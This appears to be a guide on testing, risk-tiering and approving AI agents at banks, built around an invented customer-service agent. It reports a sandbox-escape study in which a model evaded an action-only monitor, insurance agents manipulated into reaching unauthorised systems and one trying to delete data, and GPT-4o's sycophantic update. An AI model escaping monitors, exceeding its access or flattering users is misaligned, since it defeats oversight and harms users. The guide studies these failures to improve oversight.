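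A monitoring program that checks only part of a run can miss a great deal. Researchers at AISI asked models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64% of the total, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. A sponsor could easily misunderstand either the 45% or the 16% if it were reported without its denominator.

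Graders raise false alarms too. Reviewers usually check only the runs that the grader marked as failures, so they correct its false alarms but never find the failures it missed. This can bias the result, because each correction makes the agent look better. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the runs that passed.

Comparing test results with live results won't reveal a mistake that the grader makes in both. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, and they note that all their reported rates depend on those graders. If the graders had consistently missed a type of failure, the predicted and measured rates would both have been zero, and the forecast would have looked accurate.

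### Customers who try to cause failures

The upper bound describes what happens to a typical caller, but a fraudster who fails can hang up and try again. An attack that works once in 1,000 attempts, which is about the highest rate consistent with 3,000 clean runs, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000. The fraudster can use software to make the calls, and can reuse or sell any wording that works.

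The bank should therefore report how much effort went into adversarial tests, rather than turn the results into a monthly number of failures. For example, it could report that two fraud investigators spent 40 hours on 600 attempts and never got past the identity check. That gives a sponsor some idea of how hard the agent is to fool, though a more skilled attacker might need far fewer attempts. A limit on repeated calls, enforced in code, would reduce the risk whatever the true success rate is.

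### Forecasting rare failures from fewer tests

Tens of thousands of clean runs are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate how often rare failures occur from smaller samples. One method uses the fact that some requests cause failures much more often than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each request produces a failure, even when most answers to it would look fine. They then use the ten riskiest requests to project how much riskier the worst request in a larger set would be.

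The projection uses −ln *p*, where *p* is a request's failure probability. This value gets smaller as the request gets riskier. The researchers found that in the riskiest part of the range, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the value by a roughly constant factor.

Suppose the bank tests 1,000 requests. The riskiest 1% each have a failure probability of at least 1 in 1,000, and the riskiest 0.1% have one of at least 1 in 100. The negative natural logs of these probabilities are 6.91 and 4.61, and the second is about 2/3 of the first. Multiplying by 2/3 twice more gives 3.07 and then 2.05, which correspond to failure probabilities of 4.6% for the riskiest request in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000. A bank that had seen no request fail more than about 1% of the time would then expect one among 100,000 requests to fail in about one try in eight.

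Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were accurate to within a factor of ten. Across all their tests of the riskiest request, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, so it erred more often on the side of caution. The experiments used models from 2024. The method assumes that test requests resemble real ones and that attackers do not adapt, so it does not remove the problems described above.

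Another approach is to make failures more common and then correct for the increase. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often. If the altered model was 100 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, they counted that answer as one hundredth of a failure. They could estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and they generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than if they had tested the original model directly.

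The correction can fail if the altered model rarely makes a mistake that the original makes. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the few examples are then weighted so heavily that the estimate may become useless. At the bank, the altered agent might refund anyone who asked but hardly ever make the original's rarer mistake of reading a security code aloud. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which a bank that rents a commercial model doesn't have.

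Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid that requirement by testing in stages. They test a random set of prompts, keep those with the worst results, generate similar prompts and repeat. If they keep the worst tenth each time, three rounds reach results as bad as the worst 1 in 1,000. They used as few as 200 tests to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long answers. But they used artificially generated prompts, and caution that the probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

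None of these methods yet gives the bank a number that could replace its 3,000 runs. The forecast by Jones and colleagues is probably the most useful to a sponsor, because it can indicate trouble at full volume even when a small test looks clean. A low forecast is less trustworthy than a high one, because the forecast depends heavily on ten requests.

### A limited pilot

A pilot replaces simulated callers with real ones, which removes most doubts about realism. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that tests before release remain necessary but that staged release and live monitoring should now play a larger role. Reid and colleagues likewise recommend tests that expose people to possible harm gradually.

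The same arithmetic applies to a pilot. If the bank finds no failure in 2,000 real conversations, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate is about 1 in 670, or 300 failures a month at full volume. At 2,000 conversations a month, the pilot would take 15 months to reach 29,956. The bank could add the pilot conversations to its 3,000 test runs only if both used the same version of the agent and a similar mix of calls, so reporting them separately is usually clearer.

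A pilot works well for finding common faults. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 conversations, the bank would have an 86% chance of seeing at least one failure in 2,000 conversations, but on average two customers would experience one. To avoid this, the bank could first have the agent only propose actions while staff deal with the caller. This would show what the agent would do in real situations, but not how callers respond to it.

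Failures during the pilot may also go unnoticed. A customer whose security codes went to a stranger may not find out for weeks, so having no complaints by the end of the month proves little. The bank should review every pilot conversation and then wait long enough for losses to surface. A pilot with no reported problems is even weaker evidence about fraud, because criminals may not have found the agent yet, or may prefer to wait until it handles every call.

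### Stating the result to the sponsor

"100% passed" would be equally true after 30 runs and after 30,000. The head of customer service needs the number of runs, the upper bound and the main reasons to doubt it, in terms that relate to the service she manages. For the invented bank, the statement might read:

> The team ran version 2.3 of the agent once on each of 3,000 scenarios based on a random sample of September's calls. No run failed, but an earlier set on version 2.2 had two failures. At 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 calls of this kind, or 200 failures a month at full volume. The grader caught only 80 of 100 planted failures, which raises that limit to about 250 a month. The model's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 12% of runs, and the team does not know how this affected the results. A separate set of 25 runs on cards frozen by the fraud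 team had no failures, but the failure rate on such calls could still be as high as 11%. Two fraud investigators made 600 attempts over 40 hours to get past the identity check, and none succeeded. The team did not test calls made by other companies' software.

The statement should also define what counts as a failure, because the same total could consist of late refunds or of accounts handed to strangers. If the definition covers both, the team should give a separate bound for serious failures. Zero serious failures in 3,000 runs is still consistent with about 200 a month, before accounting for grader error, even if the agent made no minor mistakes either.

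## Sorting uses into risk tiers

The invented bank cannot run 3,000 simulated calls and convene a committee for every AI tool its staff want. Each use's risk tier determines how much checking it gets. For each tier, the organisation sets minimum requirements in advance for the tests, the reviewer's independence, and the seniority of the person who approves the release. Otherwise each project team would negotiate its own minimums, probably with a launch date approaching.

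The bank assigns risk tiers to uses rather than models because a staff search tool needs far less checking than a customer-service agent built on the same model.

A team assigns a use its initial risk tier before anyone has measured how often the system fails, so the tier has to depend mainly on how bad a failure could be and how many people it could affect.

### Factors in three official texts

The OCC's optional framework for examiners starts with the consequences of a failure, including whether the bank could reverse it and how it would affect customers. The other factors are the agent's autonomy and permissions. As the consequences grow, the OCC suggests tighter limits on autonomy, closer human oversight and more independent validation.

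Technical sophistication matters less in this approach. In the OCC's example, a simple payment agent could be riskier than an advanced drafting model. If the drafting model invents a policy, staff have a chance to notice before anyone acts on it. A ten-line payment program with the wrong account number pays the wrong person immediately, and may do so every night until somebody complains. This comparison assumes that staff read the drafts. If they paste them unread into letters to customers, the drafting tool is in effect writing to customers without review.

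MAS gave complexity a larger role in its November 2025 draft. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, a law firm's summary, lists impact, complexity and reliance as the three dimensions for assessing a use. According to Waystone (2026), a compliance consultancy, impact covers customers, operations and compliance. Complexity includes opaque models and problems with data, and reliance is how far critical decisions and customer outcomes depend on the AI. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reported that the final guidelines let firms tailor their approach to their risk profiles.

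ASIFMA, a trade association for financial firms in Asia, urged MAS not to make complexity a primary driver of the risk category, arguing that risk comes from how a firm uses AI, how much it relies on it and what the impact could be (ASIFMA, 2026). Its members would have less work if complex but harmless tools stayed in a low tier, but the OCC's example supports the same conclusion. Complexity still matters to testers, because a clean result on an opaque model is weaker evidence than one on a short program. A bank can therefore use complexity to choose the kind of tests and the reviewer's expertise, but not to set the tier.

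The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026 consultation draft) separates materiality from risk, which banks often combine. *Materiality* is how important a use is to the firm's viability, its critical operations and its ability to meet its legal obligations, including those to customers. *Risk* refers to the attributes of the use that could harm the firm or its customers. A use can be immaterial but still risky. For example, an agent with a minor task may have access to a large amount of sensitive data.

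Conversely, a program that forecasts how much cash the bank needs each day may be vital to the bank but unlikely to hurt a customer directly. The bank should therefore rate materiality and risk separately and let either one raise the tier, rather than averaging them, which would lose the benefit of separate ratings.

| Text | Main factors | What a bank could miss by relying on it alone |
|---|---|---|
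| OCC framework, November 2026 | Consequences, reversibility, effect on customers, autonomy, permissions | Small uses that share a fault |
| FSB draft, June 2026 | Importance to the firm; separately, power to harm the firm or its customers | Harm to people who are not customers, such as a landlord whose rent goes astray |
| MAS draft, November 2025 | Impact, complexity, reliance | A simple system with dangerous permissions, if its simplicity offsets its impact |

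### Adding up scores

Many organisations would turn such factors into a scorecard. Suppose the bank scores each use from 1 to 5 on six factors and adds the scores. A total of 6 to 13 puts a use in the low tier, 14 to 22 in the medium tier, and 23 to 30 in the high tier.

The bank then scores two systems like those in the OCC's example. One is a simple program the bank built to pay bills for a few hundred customers. The other is an advanced drafting tool that the bank rents from a supplier and uses across much of head office.

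| Factor | Bill-payment program | Drafting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Worst harm to a customer | 4 | 1 |
| Difficulty of undoing the harm | 5 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 4 | 1 |
| Complexity | 1 | 5 |
| Dependence on suppliers | 1 | 5 |
| Importance to the bank | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 16 | 16 |

Both uses end up in the medium tier, with the same tests and the same signer. The program could send a customer's rent to a stranger who refuses to return it. Its low scores for complexity, suppliers and importance offset that risk in the rating, even though they don't make the money easier to recover.

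In the extreme case, a system that scored 5 on both customer factors and 1 on everything else would total 14, only one point above the low tier. Doubling the weight of the two customer factors would help only partly, because the same system would then score 24, the midpoint of a scale from 8 to 40.

Each extra line on the scorecard also changes the weights, even if nobody intends it. The Financial Stability Board's list of sources of risk includes cyber vulnerabilities, data dependencies, explainability, reliability, substitutability, susceptibility to performance degradation, and dependence on third parties. The Board does not tell firms to add these up, but a bank that gave each one its own line would have seven lines about technology and suppliers and two about customers.

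### Letting one serious factor set the tier

The alternative is a rule under which one sufficiently serious answer decides the tier, whatever the other answers are. The bank might adopt this one:

- High tier: the system could do a customer serious harm that the bank could not fully undo (4 or 5 on both customer factors).
- Medium tier: the system could do a customer at least moderate harm (3 or more on the first factor), but does not meet the test for the high tier.
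- Low tier: everything else.

The high tier needs both conditions because some irreversible failures are trivial, such as sending an email with a spelling mistake. Under this rule, the bill-payment program goes into the high tier and the drafting tool into the low one.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on agents, also bases its tiers on consequences. The top tier of four is for irreversible harm, and the second is for significant but recoverable harm. The review's examples, however, are sorted by field. Healthcare is in the top tier and managing financial accounts is in the second, although an agent with access to bank accounts can also do irreversible harm. A bank that followed the examples instead of the definitions could put its agent a tier too low.

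Syed and colleagues also rate individual failures by how many people they could affect and whether anyone could detect them before they did harm. They call these ratings illustrative judgements, but the bank's rule has gaps on both criteria. An agent that overcharged 200,000 customers by £2 each would take £400,000 without seriously hurting any one of them. The bank therefore needs a second trigger for small harms to many people. It should also treat a harm as harder to undo if the victim may not notice for weeks.

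The best argument for scores is that they use more information. Several moderate problems together may deserve more attention than any one of them alone, and a single-factor rule cannot account for this. The rule may also put too many cases in the top tier. A committee with two hours for 40 high-tier cases would have three minutes for each, which is too little time for its approval to mean much.

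A bank can use both methods if the rule sets a minimum tier and the score can only raise it. The bank would have to leave complexity and dependence on suppliers out of the score, or the score would move the drafting tool back into the medium tier.

### The bank's agent, with and without contact details

With all five tools, the agent's worst failures are severe. It could send a customer's security codes to a thief, who may then empty her savings. The bank can replace the money, but the thief will still have her private details.

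Removing the contact-details tool would reduce the danger, but the agent could still look up a customer's address and read it to her violent former partner. To prevent that too, the bank would have to stop the look-up tool from returning addresses and card payments that show where she shops. The table scores all three versions on the original six factors.

| Factor | All five tools | No contact-details tool | Also no addresses or payment locations |
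|---|---|---|---|
| Worst harm to a customer | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Difficulty of undoing the harm | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Autonomy | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Complexity | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Dependence on suppliers | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance to the bank | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 22 | 22 | 17 |
| Tier by adding up | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Tier by the single-factor rule | High | High | Medium |

Adding up the factors gives the same tier each time, so the head of customer service would gain nothing by giving up the agent's dangerous powers. Under the single-factor rule, she can either keep all five tools and accept heavier testing and committee sign-off, or narrow the agent and sign it off herself.

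Removing only the contact-details tool eliminates one route to fraud but does not change the tier under either method. The tier depends on the worst thing the system can still do, which a team can find only by going back to the action inventory. The last version stays in the medium tier because it could still freeze the wrong card.

The head of customer service might propose keeping every tool and adding a safeguard, such as an instruction never to read out an address. The Financial Stability Board expects firms to assess both *inherent risk*, which exists before any safeguards, and *residual risk*, which remains after them. The tier's minimum tests should depend on inherent risk. If the bank lowered the tier because of a safeguard, it would also reduce the tests that could reveal whether the safeguard worked.

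Removing a tool prevents the system from performing actions that depend on it. The same applies to a limit in code, once a tester has confirmed that the software enforces it.

### From tier to tests, reviewer and signer

The table below illustrates risk tiers for the invented bank and does not come from any regulator. Each tier includes the tests of the tiers below it. The run counts assume independent runs with no serious failures and a grader that misses no failures.

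| Tier | Example | Minimum tests | Reviewer | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Drafting tool for internal memos | One test per class of action; upper bound on serious failures of 1 in 100 (about 300 runs) | A colleague outside the building team | The sponsor |
| Medium | Agent without contact details, addresses or payment locations | Every limit and every pair of conditions; upper bound of 1 in 1,000 (about 3,000 runs); a short red-team exercise | Model risk unit | The sponsor, after the reviewer reports |
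| High | Agent with all five tools | Dangerous combinations of three conditions; upper bound of 1 in 10,000 (about 30,000 runs), with a separate result for each class that could do irreversible harm; a longer red-team exercise and a capped pilot | Model risk unit, plus a fraud specialist from outside customer service | The sponsor, then the executive risk committee |

The sponsor signs even in the high tier, so that she remains accountable for a system the committee has approved. The tier determines only who normally signs, and a medium-tier case can still go to the committee if it crosses an escalation threshold.

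The number of runs rises from 3,000 to 30,000 because a model that passes 3,000 runs without a failure could still cause about 200 serious failures a month. That many might be tolerable if the failure is freezing a card in error, since staff can unfreeze it the same day, but not if it is giving someone's address to a person who intends violence.

### How tiering goes wrong

#### Sponsors who rate their own projects

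With all five tools, the agent scored 22, one point below the high tier. The head of customer service could justify a 3 for autonomy because the agent has only five tools, while a reviewer could justify a 4 because nobody approves its actions. If the head of customer service does the scoring, she may be deciding a point that affects her own budget.

The independent reviewer should confirm every tier. For a sample of uses, the reviewer should also score the system before seeing the sponsor's figures. Reviewers have their own bias, because they gain little from a launch and may be blamed for a failure. The bank should therefore record both ratings and the reasons for any difference.

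The bank can also look for a pattern of scores across all its uses. If 14 uses scored 21 or 22 and only two scored 23 or 24, sponsors have probably been lowering scores slightly to avoid a higher tier.

A single-factor rule leaves less to argue over, but a sponsor can still call a harm reversible because the bank would pay compensation. The form should require the sponsor to state what the customer would get back and how soon. A refund is an adequate answer for a duplicate payment, but not for a disclosed address.

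#### Splitting a system into small parts

Suppose the bank divides its agent into two services with separate sponsors. The first checks callers' identities and changes no records, so its sponsor proposes the low tier. The second changes contact details, but only for callers whom the first has verified, so its sponsor also proposes the low tier. Each sponsor assumes that the other service works. Neither has considered that an impostor who gets past the first service can use the second to redirect a customer's security codes.

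Engineers often build software in small parts, so the split may have been innocent. The bank should still assign one tier to everything that can act on the same account as part of the same request, including other companies' agents. The team can find these connections by tracing sequences of calls across services in the action inventory.

A project can also be split over time. The Financial Stability Board notes that firms often start with non-critical operations and move to critical ones as they gain confidence. It expects them to reassess each use periodically and after events such as a decision to expand it. Syed and colleagues warn that safeguards meant for low-tier uses get carried into more dangerous ones, often because deployment moves faster than risk assessment. At the bank, the drafting tool might first write internal memos, then letters for staff to check, and finally letters that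 go straight to customers. Each step looks small on its own, so the reviewer should compare the proposal with the last fully assessed version.

#### Many low-tier uses

Suppose the bank has 50 low-tier tools, each used 10,000 times a month. If each tool fails once in 1,000 uses, well within what the low-tier tests allow, that is 500 failures a month. Most may be trivial, but several can affect the same person. A customer in debt might have one tool summarise her complaint, another sort her request for help and a third draft the reply. A small mistake in each could leave her without help, even though none of the tools could have denied it on its own.

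Several tools may also fail at the same time. If 40 of the tools use the same rented model, one faulty update could affect all of them on the same day. Separate assessments would not show this risk, because each covers only one tool.

A "low" tier can hide differences between uses if nobody checks what they have in common. Finance has had this problem with broad risk classes. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a British research centre, describes how markets and regulators in the early 2000s for a time treated all debt with the top rating, AAA, as low risk. The rating covered both ordinary company bonds and complex securities built from pools of other securities.

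The OCC's framework does not require a bank to add up its AI risks across uses, so US banks would have to choose to do this themselves. The invented bank could keep a register of every use, with the model it runs on, the data it draws from and the customers it affects. The model risk unit could then assess a model that supports 40 tools separately from the tools, and test each update before any tool receives it. It could also follow a sample of customers through every tool that handled their cases, which would reveal harms that testing a single tool could not.

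## How sponsors agree the results

The risk tier fixes the minimum tests, but someone still has to decide whether the results are good enough to release the system. That agreement has six steps:

1. Before testing starts, the people who will judge the system write down what counts as a pass.
2. The builders freeze the version that testers will test and customers will use.
3. The testers put their results into an *evidence pack*.
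4. The independent reviewer gives a written opinion on the pack.
5. The sponsor releases the system, refuses to, or releases it with conditions.
6. The reviewer's office files the decision with its conditions and any dissent.

### Pass criteria before the tests

Suppose the invented bank's version 2.3 is the narrowed agent, with no contact-details tool and no access to addresses or payment locations. It belongs in the medium tier, so the head of customer service can sign once the model risk unit has reported. For this tier, the upper bound on serious failures must be no higher than 1 in 1,000. The 3,000 clean runs would just meet that limit if the grader caught every failure, but it caught only 80 of 100 planted failures, which raises the bound to 1 in 800, above the limit.

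If nobody had written down the criterion of 1 in 1,000, the sponsors would probably accept a result of 1 in 800 because it is close and the launch date is near. The next project's team could then ask for 1 in 700.

The Financial Stability Board generally prefers firms to set thresholds "ante hoc", before the system produces any outputs. People who have already seen the results can adjust the criteria to fit them without lying, for example by choosing a measure on which the system did well. If a mediocre agent has a 20% chance of looking good on each of six unrelated measures, it has a 74% chance (1 − 0.8⁶) of looking good on at least one.

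Another way is to redefine failure. Three failures in 3,000 runs are consistent with up to about 520 failures a month at full volume. The team might decide that one caller was unrealistic, one instruction was ambiguous, and one harm was too small to count. With no failures left, the same runs would be consistent with up to about 200 a month. Each decision may be defensible, but nobody checked the other 2,997 runs as closely for passes that should have been failures.

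*System Acceptance Testing* is part of an AI governance framework from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry. Under it, business owners, end users, developers, and staff from operations, risk, compliance and information security agree measurable criteria before testing begins. These include criteria for accuracy, security, fairness, legal compliance and what the system does when something breaks. Compliance staff might ask whether the agent recognises a complaint, and call-centre staff know how often callers cry, so involving all these groups is useful because each notices different omissions.

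FINOS also points out that a team testing ordinary software often aims to pass every test, but may accept a lower pass rate from a language model. Accepting a lower rate is sensible when the failures are in style but risky when they could cause harm, so the bank needs a separate criterion for each kind of failure.

The Financial Stability Board describes thresholds that sort results into three groups: acceptable, in need of investigation, and signs of a significant problem. The bank's criteria might look like this:

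| Measure | Accept | Test further | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on serious failures | 1 in 1,000 or lower | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500 | Above 1 in 500 |
| Agent unfreezes a card that the fraud team froze | Never in 300 runs | Never, but in fewer than 300 runs | Once or more |
| Red team gets past the identity check | Never in 600 attempts | Never, but in fewer than 600 attempts | Once or more |
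| Routine calls completed without staff | 80% or more | 70% to 80% | Under 70% |

A bound of 1 in 800 falls in the middle column, so the testers run another 750 scenarios on the same version. If all 3,750 runs finish without a failure, and the grader catches 80% of failures, the bound drops to 1 in 1,000. If one of the new runs fails, the team has to count it and cannot report only the first 3,000.

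The Financial Stability Board acknowledges that setting thresholds early is harder for agents, because an assessor has to judge the actions an agent took as well as whether it reached its goal. Testers will also find harms that nobody foresaw. The bank can allow for this by letting anyone tighten a criterion after seeing results, but letting only the executive risk committee loosen one. If a criterion changes, the pack should show both the old and new versions.

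### Freezing the version

The version the builders freeze includes the model, its instructions, the code of every tool, and the permissions. Engineers can record a *hash* of their own files, a short code computed from them that changes if anyone alters them. If the hash on the live system matches the one in the pack, customers are getting the software the testers tested. Comparing hashes on every server would probably have revealed the old code at Knight Capital.

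A bank that rents its model cannot compute a hash for it, because the supplier holds the files. It can ask for a dated version that the supplier promises not to change, and repeat a small set of test calls the day before launch. *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (Freas, Werry and Simon, 2026), a law firm's summary of the Financial Stability Board's consultation draft, describes "information gaps" about suppliers' training data and models, and "accountability gaps", where a bank is legally responsible for the results of a tool it did not build. The sponsor should find out before signing whether the supplier will promise a fixed version.

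### The evidence pack

FINOS recommends keeping every test case with its outcome, the supporting logs or screenshots, any departures from the expected result, and a link from each requirement to the tests that checked it. This is a good record of the tests performed, but a sponsor also needs to know what the testers left out and what went wrong during testing.

| Part of the pack | Contents | Warning sign |
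|---|---|---|
| System | Frozen version, tools, permissions, and anything the supplier would not disclose | The live version has a different hash |
| Scope | Action inventory, risk tier and the reasons for it | Engineers have added a tool since |
| Criteria | Thresholds, who agreed them and when, and later changes | The date is after the first test |
| Results | The testers' statistical statement, with each result beside its criterion | A pass rate without a number of runs |
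| Failures found | Every failure on every version, with its cause, the fix and the retest | Months of testing and no failures |
| Actions left untested | Each class of action, kind of caller or condition that the tests missed, why, and whom it could hurt | "None" |
| Testers' judgement | Concerns that no score captured, in the testers' own words | A summary written by the builders |
| After release | Who watches the system, and who can stop it | Nobody is on duty at weekends |

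The failures listed in the pack should include attempted actions, even those that a permission blocks, because an engineer may later widen the permission without knowing what it was blocking. A case from a large life insurance company appears in both the Board's final report, published on 15 October 2026, and DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). During testing, people could manipulate the company's AI agents into trying to reach systems they had no authority to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

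The list of untested actions is the part a team under pressure is most likely to shorten. Testers rarely have a reason to hide it, but whoever condenses their report into slides may cut it because it contains no results. A single entry in that list, such as "We did not test calls from other companies' software", may be the most important line in the pack.

A sponsor with an hour to spare can't read thousands of transcripts, so the pack should open with a summary of about two pages that puts failures and untested actions first. The logs should follow for the reviewer. According to Freas and colleagues, several large international banks now use dedicated software to keep a central inventory of their AI uses. The inventory records each use's purpose, risk rating and responsible staff, and tracks approvals and open issues. A bank that stored its packs there would automatically record when people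 agreed the criteria, which is better evidence than memory.

### The reviewer's written opinion

The reviewer should check whether the team kept to its criteria, whether the evidence supports the results, and whether anything on the untested list could seriously hurt someone. She should also repeat some of the work. At the bank, she might rerun 50 of the scenarios and read 50 transcripts that the grader passed. Her opinion ends by recommending release, release with stated conditions, or no release.

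She should finish it before the sponsor announces a view. A sponsor may reasonably ask to see a draft to correct factual errors, but the bank should keep that first draft. If the wording changes from "the tests do not support release" to "further testing would be beneficial", the executive risk committee should be able to find out why.

The Financial Stability Board suggests looking for overseers who approve an agent's recommendations every time, and a bank could check its reviewers the same way. If a reviewer has supported 60 releases in a row, all of those systems may have been good, but a second reviewer should look at a few of them.

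### OpenAI's GPT-4o release

The hardest case for a sponsor is when a model scores well but someone has a vague objection to it. OpenAI faced this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually candid account of how the company made the wrong decision.

The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal to the model's training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

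The company then checked the update in four ways:

- Automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good.
- Safety tests, which could block a release, mostly looked for harm by malicious users.
- In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares the two groups, the small number who tried the update seemed to like it.
- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

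None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for a while and had researchers working on related problems. The update scored well, but a few testers had a bad feeling about it. The company released it anyway, mainly because users had responded well.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Staff changed its system prompt late that night and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The updated model had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it had even supported delusions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even an uncommon kind of bad answer could have reached many people.

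Fixing the criteria in advance would probably not have prevented this, because nobody would have written a criterion for sycophancy. The A/B test was also badly suited to finding the fault, since people tend to like an assistant that flatters them. The test's measures included the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped train the model. The bank could make a similar mistake with customer satisfaction scores, because an impostor who had talked the agent into unfreezing a stolen card would give it a high score.

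OpenAI has since committed to treating deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. Testers' unease now formally counts in the decision, which it did not before.

It is still unclear how much weight testers' unease should carry. OpenAI does not report how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, and an organisation that stopped every release on a hunch would release very little. A more practical rule is to delay the decision when a tester has a hunch that something is wrong. The tester picks out the conversations that felt wrong, the team works out what they have in common, and someone writes a test for it before the sponsor signs. A few days of this might have let OpenAI measure the fault that testers described as "slightly off".

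### A bank that postponed its trading model

By contrast, a large international bank described in the Financial Stability Board's draft postponed a machine-learning model for its trading business and kept its existing model, which did not use AI. The bank had expected the new model to perform better, but in tests it did not consistently do so, and its stability was one of the problems. Its training data did not represent the data it would process in use, and other features did not fit the conditions in which it would run. It was also more complex, which made it harder to assess.

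The bank had made its decision easier, because it had a clear standard in the old model's performance and could refuse the new model without giving up anything it already had. The case is still weaker evidence of a good process than it might seem, because the test results and the bank's interests supported the same decision. The bank loses money on a bad trading model, but a bad customer-service agent may save it money while harming customers.

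### The sponsor's conflict of interest

Suppose the agent will save the customer-service department £100,000 a month. Three more weeks of testing would cost the department about £70,000 in lost savings, which the head of customer service would see in her next budget report. If skipping those tests lets a fault through, the harm will fall mostly on customers, some months later and perhaps after she has changed jobs.

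The procedure leaves sign-off with the sponsor because she knows the customers and has the staff and budget to meet any conditions. If somebody else signed, she could blame that person for every later failure. Because she also has an interest in launching, the procedure needs something to balance it.

#### A reviewer's veto

A veto lets a reviewer stop a release before anyone is hurt, without having to persuade the sponsor. If OpenAI had given one of its uneasy testers a veto, that tester could have stopped the update. But a cautious reviewer may use the veto too freely, and a sponsor who knows that someone else can stop a bad release may read the pack less carefully.

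A reviewer's veto can suspend the release, stopping the sponsor from signing until the executive risk committee decides. That way, the reviewer cannot block a useful system permanently, and the sponsor cannot overrule her alone. The committee should see how often each reviewer objects and how often the committee agrees with the objection.

#### Joint signature

FINOS recommends formal sign-off by the business owner and, where appropriate, others such as the head of risk or a delegate of the chief information security officer. A second signer has different incentives and needs no special power to withhold a signature. The danger is that the head of risk assumes the business has thought about its customers, while the business assumes the head of risk has checked the tests.

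The remedy is to have the sponsors sign different statements. In the FINOS version, one sign-off confirms that the system met all its criteria and acknowledges the remaining risks. The bank could split this sign-off, so that the head of risk confirms that the criteria were met and the head of customer service accepts the remaining risks. After a failure, the bank would know which statement was wrong.

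#### Personal accountability in law

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named managers in financial firms personally answerable for the parts of the business they run. HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) explains that these managers have to show they understood and controlled the risks in their area. According to the software vendor Aveni, FCA executive director David Geale told Members of Parliament that individuals are "on the hook" for harm AI does to consumers.

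The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that no senior manager has a prescribed responsibility for AI, so each firm allocates it. Several managers may have to answer for the same tool. Addleshaw Goddard thinks a business manager is unlikely to avoid responsibility by pointing to the colleagues who run IT or risk. At the invented bank, the head of customer service may be too junior to count as a senior manager under the regime. If so, the duty would fall to an executive above her. The sign-off should name that executive, who should also read the pack's summary.

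Managers must take "reasonable steps", but what that means for AI is unclear. The House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended in January 2026 that the FCA publish practical guidance on accountability by the end of the year, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The FCA does not plan rules specific to AI, but its October examples of good and poor practice should help firms apply the existing ones, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). But Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argued that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects. The FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance may be more useful. The software vendor Curvestone reads it as linking reasonable steps to tests before deployment and monitoring afterwards. If that reading is right, the evidence pack would be a large part of a manager's defence.

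A manager does not need to know how a neural network works to ask which actions nobody tested, or to refuse to sign until someone answers. Some in the industry object that holding managers accountable for AI systems they do not fully understand is too burdensome, but the objection is fairly weak for a release decision. HCR Law reports that the FCA considers it reasonable to expect managers to understand these systems.

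A more serious weakness of accountability is that penalties come only after the harm. While the standard stays vague, a nervous manager may also care more about extensive records than a safe system. A bill introduced in May 2026 would change the regime by letting firms notify the FCA of senior appointments instead of seeking approval first, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). It would also repeal detailed requirements for the statements that set out each manager's responsibilities. A firm's own sign-off records would then matter more as evidence of who was responsible for what.

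The suspensive veto is probably the most effective of the three remedies at preventing a bad release. Personal accountability gives the sponsor a reason to want a strong reviewer, because a manager who overrode a written objection would struggle to argue that she had taken reasonable steps.

### Conditions and dissent

Results often justify a limited release. For mild concerns, the Financial Stability Board suggests further testing and closer monitoring. Firms can also use *compensating controls*, such as adding human oversight or limiting the system to lower-risk work. The Board notes that these controls are often temporary, lasting until the firm fixes the underlying problem.

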